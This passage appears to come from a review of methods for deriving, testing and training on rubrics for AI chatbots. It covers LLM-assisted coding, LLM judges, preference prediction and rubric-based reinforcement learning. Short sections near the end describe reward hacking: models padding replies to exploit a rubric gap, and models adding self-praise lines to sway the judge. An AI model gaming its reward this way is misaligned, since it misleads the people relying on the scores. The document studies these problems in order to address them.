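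The experts next rated a new batch of model-generated codes from 1 to 4. The model's explanations of why it had chosen a passage received the highest average score, 3.21, though some experts warned that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look strong. The balance between surface and underlying meaning received the lowest, 2.59, partly because the prompt asked for "semantic" codes, which stay close to what people literally said. If the prompt had asked for underlying meanings, the model might have found more of them, or might have made some up.

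The team tried five combinations of models for the themes and had three experts rate the most promising set. Most of its nine themes scored well. The last, on supportive infrastructure and leadership, received a median rating of 1 out of 4 for clear boundaries, and the experts wanted to merge it into another theme. A rubric with two overlapping themes would penalize the same fault twice.

### Saturation when a model does the coding

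If a model codes each interview as it comes in, a team might hope to stop interviewing when the model finds no new codes. De Paoli and Mathis (2024), in *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric*, tested whether a model reaches that point. GPT-3.5 read the interviews separately and returned about 15 codes for each. A second prompt then compared each code with those already on the list and kept it only if none had the same meaning.

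| Interviews | Codes in total | Unique codes | Unique / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with teachers of data science | 135 | 53 | 0.39 |
| 39 with software engineers | 534 | 66 | 0.12 |

In both sets, the number of unique codes rose in a roughly straight line, without the clear plateau that Guest's team found with human analysts. A likely reason is that the model had to name the 15 most relevant themes in each interview. An analyst who hears nothing new can reuse old codes, but a model with this quota will name about 15 themes every time, and the check for duplicates will miss some variations on earlier codes.

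De Paoli and Mathis also suggest that each interview keeps adding new codes because there may be hundreds of valid ones. Their counts don't fit this explanation if all the codes are equally likely, because 534 random draws from 300 codes would produce about 250 different ones, and the model produced 66. The counts would fit better if a few codes were very common and many were rare, which is also what human analysts tend to find.

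De Paoli and Mathis propose measuring saturation by the ratio of unique to total codes, where a lower ratio means more saturation. A careless check for duplicates also lowers this ratio. If the check merged "gave the answer too early" with "confirmed a finished answer", the tutoring rubric would lose a distinction it needs, yet the study would look more complete. They checked whether any duplicates remained among the 66 codes, but not whether the model had wrongly discarded codes with a different meaning. The ratio therefore depends more on the prompts than on whether a team has interviewed enough people.

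### Can a judge recognize a good interpretation?

A team that codes with one model could use another to check the codes. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, using 712 excerpts from interviews with eight maths teachers. Five models each wrote a one-sentence interpretation of every excerpt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 interpretations, and people rated 60 of them, 12 from each model.

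The judge's ranking of the five models correlated with the people's ranking at 0.60, but with only five models this could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Han and colleagues recommend using a judge to eliminate the worst models, because the judge and the people put the same two at the bottom. Two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two 10% of the time. One of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also often stopped mid-sentence, which people can easily notice without a judge.

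The judge was worse at scoring individual sentences. It gave 59 of the 60 the top mark for coherence. When an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it contained information "not explicitly stated". Another model turned "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" into a description of extensive experience as an educator, which the judge rated 5 and people rated 2.22.

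Part of the problem was that the judge and the people used different rubrics. The judge followed Amazon's ready-made definition of faithfulness, which penalizes unsupported information, while the people's rubric rewarded capturing implied meaning. A newer judge with the people's rubric might do much better. But a standard faithfulness check is still unsuitable for qualitative codes. For example, a coder might suggest that the tutoring student who copied the answer and then couldn't do the next problem had mistaken having the answer for understanding it. A teacher might find that code the most useful in the interview, but the check would probably mark it as unsupported.

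### Taxonomies written by models

In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) gave models bug reports, code and logs that software researchers had sorted by hand into eight taxonomies. They tried two methods, each with five models. In TnT-LLM, a model summarizes every case, then drafts categories and revises them batch by batch. CLIMB groups cases with similar text, and a model then names the groups.

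On a five-point quality scale, TnT-LLM's taxonomies averaged within 0.02 points of the human ones, while CLIMB's were almost a full point lower and were particularly weak on overlap between categories. For example, for a build that failed because a connection timed out, the researchers had a category called "Timeout Issues" and TnT-LLM had a similar one, but CLIMB had both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness". Grouping by wording works when a report names its own topic, but less well when someone has to infer the cause, because failures with the same cause can look quite different.

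The task was easier than it would be in practice because Nakashima's team gave both methods the number of layers and categories in the human taxonomy, which a team starting from nothing wouldn't know. Even so, TnT-LLM produced an average of 307 categories for one dataset, while the researchers had 92. It recovered 96% of the human categories by a measure that accepts similar wording, but a list three times as long has many more chances to match.

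Models also did most of the evaluation. Nakashima's team first confirmed that three LLMs' quality ratings agreed with two people's about as well as the two people agreed with each other. The LLMs then scored the taxonomies' quality and sorted the cases into the finished categories. At the most detailed level, their average alpha was between 0.57 and 0.65 for TnT-LLM's taxonomies, depending on the model that wrote them, and 0.59 for the human ones. No people tried to apply the machine-made categories, so it is unclear whether a developer would find them as easy to use.

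Researchers had spent 328 hours on two of the taxonomies. TnT-LLM generated its versions in about 2.3 hours, not counting the time to label individual cases. A team could discard half of such a draft and still save time.

### When models agree with each other

AdaMAST, the system in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, writes a new taxonomy for each agent system and accepts it once four LLM annotators agree closely enough. The paper acknowledges that their agreement shows that they apply the codes consistently, not that the codes are correct.

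LLMs can agree with each other much more than they agree with people. In AdaMAST's comparison, four LLMs labelled 117 traces that four software engineers had already annotated. After a round of discussion, pairs of LLMs had a kappa of 0.59 to 0.79 on detailed codes, but the panel's kappa with the engineers was only about 0.34. The panel's kappa with the engineers was higher, at 0.73, on three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system). The discussion probably raised the models' agreement with each other on detailed codes, and translating AdaMAST's codes into the engineers' 20 categories may have lowered their agreement with the engineers. However, the same gap could appear if the models shared errors.

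Suppose a fault is present in half of all traces, and two annotators each label 80% of traces correctly:

| | Agreement | Kappa | Correct when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 68% | 0.36 | 94% |
| They make the same errors | 100% | 1.00 | 80% |

If two annotators each assign the correct binary label to 80% of traces and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of traces and both are wrong on 4%, so a label they agree on is right 64 times out of 68. If they make the same errors, kappa is 1, but the second annotator adds no information.

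Language models are likely to make the same errors because developers train them on much of the same text, and sometimes on the outputs of other models. Models in a panel usually also get the same prompt. If four models have all learned to treat praise as good teaching, they may all approve when the tutoring chatbot praises a wrong answer.

People who trained together also share errors, but a team can recruit a teacher, a student and a parent, whose experiences of tutoring differ, and keep them from discussing the traces. Using models from different companies protects less against shared errors. In the AdaMAST tests on broad areas, a mixed panel agreed with the engineers more than four copies of GPT-5.4 did when one annotator's mark was enough to count a failure (0.68 against 0.63). When two annotators had to agree, the four copies did better (0.63 against 0.50).

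### Which steps to delegate

The best-supported use of language models is splitting comments into aspects and linking each aspect to a passage in the trace. Models did this well in AutoLibra, and a person can check a link in seconds by reading the passage. A model can also serve as an extra coder and add its codes to the shared pool, as long as people code some of the material first.

Models can also draft the groups, but someone has to revise them. The tutoring team could show a teacher the comments a model put under each criterion and ask which ones don't belong. The teacher should look especially for criteria that overlap and for distinctions too fine to matter.

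A model-written draft taxonomy may need less work if the team only wants to repair an agent. In the AdaMAST tests, a coding agent solved 25 of 50 problems with no prompts to review its own work, and 30 when it wrote free-form reflections. Two taxonomies were about equally useful to it. It solved 34 problems when it checked itself against the human-made MAST taxonomy, and 35 with one that a model had written from the agent's own traces.

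A model judge can apply finished criteria about visible behaviour if a check against a sample of human labels shows that it is accurate. Using its findings to reach an overall verdict is riskier. In another AdaMAST test, models predicted whether a run had succeeded. Their accuracy on one set of maths problems fell by 13 to 24 percentage points when they first had to go through the taxonomy code by code, because they took flaws in successful runs as signs of failure.

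The results don't support letting a model decide when a team has done enough interviews, whether a code captures what a speaker meant, or whether a taxonomy is correct. To check the taxonomy, the tutoring team could ask a teacher and a student who haven't seen the models' labels to apply the criteria separately to the same 50 traces. If the models agree with each other much more than with the teacher or the student, someone should read the disputed traces before trusting the models.

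## Testing criteria against human preferences

Even if annotators apply the tutoring team's rubric consistently and it covers everything students and teachers mentioned, students could still prefer the replies that score lowest on it. The team can check this by showing students pairs of replies and comparing their choices with the replies' scores.

This comparison tests predictive validity, which is how well scores on a set of criteria predict an outcome that played no part in building those criteria. Researchers often overlook that last condition. In the slop study, the same annotators supplied the codes and the verdicts, and most of AutoLibra's held-out feedback came from people whose other comments had shaped its criteria.

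### Freezing the criteria

In the most demanding version of the test, the team fixes the rubric's wording and weights, the judge, and the judge's prompt before collecting any choices. It then collects preferences from students it has not interviewed, with questions and replies it did not use to write the criteria. The judge scores each reply, and the team counts how often the student chose the one with the higher score. If the team rewords a criterion after seeing the choices, it has to collect new choices to test the new wording.

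Medical researchers have long developed patient questionnaires in this order. To measure fatigue in people with arthritis, they interview patients, turn what the patients say into draft items such as "I was too tired to cook", and ask other patients what they take each item to mean. They then give the draft to a new, larger sample. They usually drop or reword an item if nearly everyone answers it the same way or if answers to it don't correlate with answers to the other items. They also check whether scores stay stable in patients whose condition hasn't changed and correlate with other measures of the illness. The interviews make it likely that the items cover what matters to patients, but researchers don't treat them as proof that the scores measure fatigue well.

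A rubric needs one more check than a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves, because a judge applies the rubric to someone else's text and may misread it.

### From criteria to a probability

The team can learn more by modelling how likely each choice was:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \sum_j w_j\,(c_{jA} - c_{jB})$$

$c_{jA}$ and $c_{jB}$ are the verdicts on criterion $j$ for the two replies, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, as in a rubric score. The first expression is the logistic function, which equals 0.5 when $z$ is zero and approaches 1 as $z$ grows.

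Suppose the team adds a criterion the analyst left out, which is whether a reply asks what the student has tried. Reply A asks this, explains the right step and then gives the answer. Reply B doesn't give the answer, but it explains the wrong step and asks nothing.

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | Difference | Equal weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the sticking point | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
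| Leaves the final answer to the student | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Asks what the student has tried | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.3 |

With equal weights, $z$ is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and the probability that a student chooses A is 0.73. With the fitted weights, $z$ is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the probability is 0.57.

Fitted weights come from logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely. The invented fitted weights here would mean that students care most about help with the sticking point and slightly dislike the question about their attempt, as the older student in the interviews did. Equal and fitted weights both predict that A wins, so counting correct predictions can't distinguish them on this pair. But if students chose A in 58 of 100 such pairs, the fitted weights would look better. On a pair that differs only in the question about the attempt, the two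 sets predict different winners. Equal weights give the reply that asks the question a 0.73 chance of winning, and the fitted weights give it 0.43.

A regression with enough criteria will find some pattern in any set of choices, so the team has to fit the weights on some pairs and test them on others. The regression also can't separate criteria that always occur together. If every reply that withholds the answer also asks about the student's attempt, the choices won't show which of the two the students minded. And if both replies in every pair meet a criterion, the regression can't estimate its weight.

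### What 500 choices can show

If a rubric predicts 70% of 500 choices correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 4 percentage points. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish the rubric from a coin flip, but not from a rival rubric that predicts 68% correctly. The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent. If 50 students make ten choices each, and the rubric's correct predictions have a correlation of 0.1 within each student, the data provide only as much information as about 263 independent choices, and the margin grows to 5.5 points.

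Testing two rubrics on the same pairs is more efficient than testing them on separate pairs, but only the pairs on which they disagree help show which is better. If they disagree on 100 of 500 pairs and one rubric is right on 60 of those, fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

No rubric can reach 100% accuracy, because people who see the same two replies sometimes choose differently. Suppose 75% of students prefer the same reply in every pair. A perfect rubric would always pick the majority's favourite and would still match only 75% of individual choices. Two random students would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. A rubric with 65% accuracy would therefore match students better than they match each other, and would have gained 15 of the 25 percentage points available above chance (50%).

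The team can estimate this ceiling by giving some of the pairs to several students, and can check whether each student is consistent by repeating a few pairs later, as Zhang's team did with a research idea. The rubric also has to beat simpler predictors, so the team should report how often students chose the longer reply and how often the same judge is right without the rubric.

### TRACE: users and judges on code

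In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) fitted this kind of regression to programmers' choices. Their framework, TRACE, covers chat about code, edits that a user requests for a highlighted passage, and code completion, where an editor offers two ways to continue a file. Each dataset contains about 500 pairs in which a user picked one of two models' outputs.

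Three engineers reviewed 30 samples from each dataset and explained the preferences in detail, and a language model condensed their explanations into general criteria. Separately, GPT-4o described how the outputs differed in 90 samples per dataset. A model then merged the two lists into ten criteria for each setting. GPT-5.1 decided which output in each pair better satisfied each criterion, and the team fitted one regression to the users' choices and one to the choices of each of 13 judges. The judges included general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, specialized judges and reward models.

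The judges as a group weighted eight of the 30 items significantly more or less than users did. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued solutions adapted to the user's problem. In code completion, they overvalued functional and logical alignment and undervalued explicit, clear code. For example, one user writing a function about stock prices chose the completion that spelled out the first case, but five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict preferred the version that left it implicit.

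The findings for individual judges are less certain. Mittal's team lists 35 significant differences among 390 combinations of judge and item, but about 20 would appear by chance at the usual 5% level. The test also treats the users' weights as exact, although the team estimated them from 500 choices.

The best judges picked the user's choice only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance:

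| Setting | Best judge | Accuracy | People's agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| Code edits | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 66.7% |

The accuracy figures count only pairs on which the judge kept its verdict when the team swapped the order of the outputs. Atla Selene 1 was right on 24.4% of all chat pairs, which implies it gave a consistent verdict on only about 36% of them. For code edits, Skywork Critic's 56.1% accuracy is based on roughly 285 pairs, so the margin of error is almost 6 points. Since it was also the best of 13 judges, it may be no better than chance.

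The human figures come from only 30 examples per setting, so the true value of the 66.7% figure could be anywhere from 49% to 81%. If the human figures are roughly right, a chat judge has little room to improve on the pairs it can decide and would gain much more from becoming less sensitive to the order of the responses.

TRACE took its items partly from the pairs they later had to explain, so it doesn't test criteria that were fixed in advance. A model did all the scoring. When GPT-5.1 repeated it, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91, which rules out much random error but not a consistent misreading of an item. The team compares the weights of users and judges but doesn't report how well the items predict new choices, or whether the engineers' items do better than the model's. It kept only completions where the user had accepted the second suggestion, to exclude people who take the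 first without comparing. This is sensible, but the weights may not describe programmers in a hurry.

### ResearchQA: adding a rubric to a judge's opinion

A rubric can also supplement a judge's overall verdict. For *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) had a model write rubrics for 21,400 research questions, drawing largely on survey articles in which experts summarize their field. Annotators with PhD-level expertise then chose between pairs of AI answers, and agreed with one another 84% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with these experts was 12.7 points lower than that without a rubric and 9.6 points lower with the rubrics.

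The judge first compares the two answers twice, once in each order, and the winner of each comparison gets 4 points. It then rates each answer from 0 to 4 on how fully it covers each of up to eight rubric items. If answer A wins both comparisons and gets 20 points for coverage, its total is 28, so it beats answer B if B gets 25 points for coverage but loses if B gets 30.

A gain of 3 points is modest, given that the experts thought 87% of the rubric items deserved at least a sentence in a good answer. But an item can't distinguish between two answers that both cover it, and it can be worth including without being the reason anyone prefers an answer. So experts' approval of a criterion is weak evidence that it will predict their choices.

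Yifei and colleagues treat the 84% as an upper bound for the judge, but a judge could exceed it, because it can agree with the majority more often than individual experts agree with each other.

### Criteria mined from choices

Interviewers start from what people say. Several teams have gone the other way and had a model infer criteria from preference data.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a model each pair of outputs with the person's choice and ask for principles that would explain it, such as choosing the more polite output. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the team keeps those that match people's choices more often than they contradict them.

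A GPT-4o judge given principles drawn from 65 pairs did about as well on 65 new pairs as a judge without principles. When the team reversed all the labels, the judge with principles matched 66% of them, compared with 27% for the judge without. Written criteria apparently help most when people's preferences differ from the model's default judgments. A tutoring team may therefore gain more from a criterion about withholding the answer than from one about being polite.

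*CritiQ* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) got a larger gain from only 25 to 30 pairs. Its system selects training text for language models, so annotators chose the better of two texts rather than two replies. A model judges each pair on one criterion at a time, and a majority vote decides. Another model rewords criteria that lead to too many errors and replaces the worst. On new pairs, the judge matched people's choices 87.3% of the time with the finished criteria and 76.0% without any.

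However, Guo's team kept only the test pairs that three annotators agreed on. This removes the pairs that people find difficult, so the 87.3% isn't comparable with the results from TRACE. The system also started with criteria from a collection of 342 that a model had extracted from earlier papers. Without that collection or the rewording, accuracy was 75.9%, so criteria that the model made up and never revised added nothing.

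TRACE's model-written items are based on a method from *VibeCheck*, by Dunlap and colleagues. One model call describes how the outputs in a batch differ, and another merges the descriptions into a list. Because the list is drawn from the outputs, it can include a difference that no user has mentioned. A regression then tests whether that difference is related to users' choices.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use statistics even to find the differences between replies. They convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's. A small network learns to express these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model names the features, and a logistic regression estimates how each one affects which reply people choose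 when reply length is held constant.

Across seven datasets, these features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. Chance is 0.5, so a short, readable list achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. A model also compared the features with people's written explanations for 5,000 choices and judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature. But 33.3% matched at least one of four random inactive features, so much of the overlap is probably due to chance.

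Criteria for preferring a winning reply can look similar to those for preferring a losing one. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied 10,794 pairs from LMArena, a site where users vote on models' replies. GPT-4o generated reasons for preferring each reply in a pair. Software then sorted the reasons into two groups by meaning, but the groups were unrelated to which replies had won. Some reasons also conflicted, such as a preference for detailed answers in one case and concise ones in another.

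Jia and colleagues' conclusion that people have no unified preferences on subjective questions is too strong, because GPT-4o supplied the reasons for both sides, which may not be the users' own. Movva's team found features that predicted votes on the same site. For instance, headings, lists and bold type raised a reply's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. But when two annotators checked 50 pairs for Jia's team, they found both replies acceptable in over 92% of them. Many votes on subjective questions may therefore be close calls that no set of criteria could predict well.

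Mined criteria can describe only differences among the replies that people saw. If no chatbot in the data asked what a student already knew, no method could mine a criterion for doing so, but a student could bring it up in an interview.

### What people say and what they choose

Criteria from interviews are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want. How well they predict people's choices depends on how closely they match revealed preferences, the preferences those choices imply.

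*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI replies, using the public dataset PRISM. Its 1,396 participants first rated how much seven qualities of a reply, including factuality, creativity and safety, mattered to them. They then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. Length had the strongest association with these ratings, although the survey did not ask about it. A reply that was one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.6 points higher out of 100.

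Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used simple text measures, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words as a stand-in for factual content. People who cared more about a quality didn't give higher ratings to replies that scored higher on its measure. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08.

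The researchers then used other participants' impressions of each model. People who prioritized factuality, for example, tended to rate models higher if others had found them factual. A team that relied on counting capital letters would have missed this effect, which averaged 0.93 points across the seven qualities and disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality. It is small compared with the 52-point range of ratings within a typical conversation.

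People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave less weight to length, but their general priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict this. So an interviewer would probably learn more by showing a student a reply and asking what to change than by asking how important clarity is.

People may also know what they want but struggle to write it down. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between two lotteries 13 times and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. On 13 new pairs, an agent given the instructions matched 71% of the person's choices, and an agent given the earlier choices matched 74%. An agent given only two of the earlier choices did as well as the one given the instructions.

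Instructions that an AI wrote for the same task did about as well as the full set of choices, so words could convey the information. An interviewer who asks follow-up questions might help people find those words, but Ellis and Huang didn't test this, and lotteries are very different from explanations of algebra. About a quarter of the participants communicated better through instructions than through choices. Most people couldn't tell which worked better for them, and those who had to pick one of the two agents did no better than chance.

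The reasons people give for their preferences look much more accurate when researchers test them on the texts that prompted them. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers highlighted good and poor passages in a human and a machine translation. Excluding ties, they preferred the version with the better balance of highlighted words in 691 of 755 judgments. But they could have highlighted passages to justify a choice they had already made, and nobody used the highlights to predict which translation of another book they would prefer.

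### The missing test of interview criteria

A search found no studies that derived criteria from interviews and then tested them on people's later choices between AI outputs. A single search could easily have missed some, especially as teachers, doctors and software researchers use different terms for similar work. TRACE comes close because it used engineers' written explanations, but it merged the engineers' criteria with a model's and used some of the same data to build and analyse the criteria.

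The nearest comparison is in maths tutoring. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used a three-step framework that earlier researchers had built from interviews with four expert tutors. They also had GPT-4o write a guide from 320 conversations showing how a novice and an expert each responded to a pupil's mistake.

GPT-4o then used each guide to respond to mistakes in 122 new conversations and rated the responses from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Responses written with the guide based on what experts did scored 0.25 points higher than those written with the guide based on what experts said. In a second experiment, novice tutors wrote the responses, and the difference was 0.52 points on usefulness and caring.

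Cho and colleagues interpret this as evidence that experts know more than they can put into words, which is plausible, but the scoring criteria also favoured GPT-4o's guide. Its instructions for tutors are to acknowledge the pupil's effort and finish with encouragement, while encouragement is one of ten possible strategies in the interview framework. GPT-4o's guide had its clearest advantage in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment.

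Seeing the experts' behaviour mattered, because a guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations was no better than the interview framework. But no pupil chose between the responses, and some might have found the extra encouragement annoying.

### Reading a mismatch

Suppose the tutoring team runs the frozen test and finds that students tend to reject replies that ask what they have tried, even though several teachers had requested that replies do this. Dropping the criterion straight away would be a mistake, because the result has several possible causes.

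The judge may have misapplied the criterion, for example by counting "Does that make sense?" at the end of a reply as a question about the student's attempt. Two people can mark the criterion on 50 pairs and compare their marks with the judge's. If the judge's marks differ from theirs, the team should correct the judge's prompt and rescore all the pairs before drawing any conclusions about students.

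The people who chose may also not want the same things as the people interviewed. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled the preferences of individual readers of creative writing. General readers mostly fell into one group and literary critics and other experts into another, and the two groups weighted features of the text differently. The tutoring team could show the same pairs to the teachers it interviewed. If the teachers prefer the replies that ask questions and the students don't, both groups may have described their preferences accurately, and the team has to decide whose choices should count.

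Another possibility is that students are rewarding length or flattery. A reply that asks about the attempt may be short because it stops to wait for an answer, so students who like long replies will tend to reject it. Adding length and praise to the regression partly corrects for this. The team could better isolate the effect of the question by editing each pair of replies to be equally long and differ only in whether they ask about the attempt.

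If the mismatch remains after these checks, the interviewees may have misreported what influences them. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), participants rated accurate answers as more important than confident but inaccurate ones, yet often chose the more appealing answer over the more accurate one. Even then, the choices don't automatically overrule the interviews. A student may sincerely want to learn algebra but, late at night, still pick the reply that states the answer, and the company has to decide which wish its chatbot should serve.

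### Criteria that people's choices can't test

Some criteria are right even if they don't predict what people prefer. On LMArena, Movva's team found that refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and that the votes against refusals often favoured toxic content. In HH-RLHF, another preference dataset, replies that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win than replies that refused. A criterion about refusing dangerous requests would therefore get a negative weight on LMArena and a positive weight on HH-RLHF, even though the requests would be equally dangerous.

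Serious faults may also be too rare for a regression to estimate their effect on preferences. Suppose only five of 500 pairs contain a reply with a dangerous medical dose. Even if people chose the safe reply all five times, the evidence would be weak, because five flips of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16. The fitted weight would be very uncertain and could easily mislead a team that used it to set priorities.

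The team needs to test these criteria against an outcome other than human preferences. A pharmacist can check whether replies that meet the criterion about doses are safe. For a rule against praising invalid algebra, the team can test whether students are more likely to solve the next problem alone after getting replies that follow the rule.

Before collecting any choices, the team should decide which criteria have to predict those choices and which it will keep regardless. Otherwise it could keep any criterion that failed by declaring it a matter of safety.

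## Using the criteria as a training reward

A missing criterion in a rubric makes some scores too high when a team compares finished chatbots. If the team trains a chatbot on the same rubric, the chatbot learns to produce whatever scores well, including replies that score well only because that criterion is missing.

Most studies of rubric training use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same prompt, a judge scores each one, and training makes the replies that beat their group's average more likely. How strongly it pushes depends on each reply's advantage:

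$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reply's score. If the tutoring chatbot writes four replies that score 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, their advantages are 1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. The advantages depend only on differences within the group, so a criterion that all four replies meet does not help separate them.

### Exploiting a gap

Because of a gap in the tutoring rubric, training would push the chatbot toward long replies that explain every step. One criterion is whether a reply addresses the step where the student is stuck, but many students describe that step vaguely. Suppose the chatbot guesses the right step 70% of the time. A short reply that covers one step and leaves the answer open scores 1.0 if the guess is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, which averages 0.82. A long reply that explains every step and stops just before the answer always scores 1.0.

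Training would therefore make long replies more common until almost every student got one. The parent in the interviews had made a similar complaint, that the chatbot explained the part the child already knew. The analyst wrote a criterion only for the other half of the complaint, about the part where the child was stuck. The missing criterion would hardly have mattered in an evaluation where one reply in 20 had this problem.

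*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder trick that other researchers saw during rubric training. Models began to praise their own replies with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the judge to rate the advice as relevant.

### Rubrics that models write

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. For each question, GPT-4o or o3-mini used a reference answer to write a rubric. Each rubric was supposed to have 7 to 20 items, each with an importance label, and the average was 7.5 items.

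A reference answer can contain too little to base a rubric on. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. o3-mini wrote seven rubric items from it, only one of which tests what the sentence says. Another item treats an explanation of immulcifiers as important, so a reply that asked what the word meant would lose credit.

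The rubrics still worked better than no rubrics. In the best version, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating. Compared with a model trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini judged both the training replies and the HealthBench results, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini tends to rate highly. This is less likely to explain the GPQA gain because the questions have fixed answers.

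A second experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training, which made it possible to compare physicians' rubrics with model-written ones:

| Training reward | Score on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
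| Model-written rubric from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians also wrote the rubrics for the test, which should have favoured the model trained on physicians' rubrics. A difference of 1.1 points without a margin of error doesn't show that the model-written rubrics were better. Still, the result gives a team with good reference answers little reason to pay physicians for every item. The paper says that even its weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" ratings with a reference answer, but the table shows a gap of only 0.3 points.

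Gunjal's team also tried using the same generic criteria, such as conciseness, for every prompt, and these did worse than rubrics written for each question. Interviews tend to produce general criteria too, so they may have the same problem. But the team's criteria didn't come from interviews, and criteria based on real complaints might have done better.

### The closest case to an interview-based reward

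Shan and Shao's survey groups rubric-training methods by whether they use fixed principles, rubrics for particular prompts, criteria for reasoning steps, or criteria that change during training. The survey has no category for criteria derived from interviews, and a search found no study that used such criteria as a reward. Most evidence about interview-derived rewards is therefore indirect and comes from rubrics that models wrote.

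*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using criteria from interviews and qualitative coding as a training reward. The team, at the investment company Vanguard, trained a small model to reword questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 reworded questions from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. Four points recurred in the explanations and became the criteria: keeping the meaning (weight 0.35), keeping important names and numbers (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). Deriving criteria from the explanations resembles coding, although the paper describes neither interviews nor thematic analysis.

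The reward combined a judge's score on these criteria with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. Without any rewording, the answer was in the top three results for 71.91% of questions. Training on the automatic measure alone barely changed this, at 71.94%. Adding the rubric raised it to between 73.62% and 74.00%, depending on the rubric's weight in the reward.

The gain is modest but consistent. It doesn't show that the experts' explanations were necessary, because Bansal's team didn't test a model-written rubric that didn't use them. A model might well have suggested the same four criteria. The team checked the rubric against experts' grades before training, but those grades came from the same set of examples as the explanations. The main test also used Natural Questions, a collection of ordinary web searches, so it required little financial expertise.

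Another advantage of graded criteria, whoever writes them, is that replies that all fail can still receive different scores. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the reward is pass or fail, a group of eight replies has a 43% chance of containing only failures, and the model learns nothing from such a group. In Bansal's comparison, only 6.5% of groups had any variation in a pass-or-fail reward, but about 44% did when the rubric was included.

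### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues try to close gaps in a rubric during training. They start with criteria that people wrote for each prompt, on average 10.4 for general questions and 18.0 for expert questions in science and maths. At each training step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of replies, each with one reply from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain.

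This improved results by up to 8% over training with the original rubrics alone. The trained models also did better on held-out prompts that the team scored using only human-written criteria, so the improvement wasn't just from meeting the criteria the method had added.

Rezaei's team gives a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some of them, the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing ones. This bound supports adding criteria that belong in the true reward, but it doesn't account for the harm from adding a wrong one.

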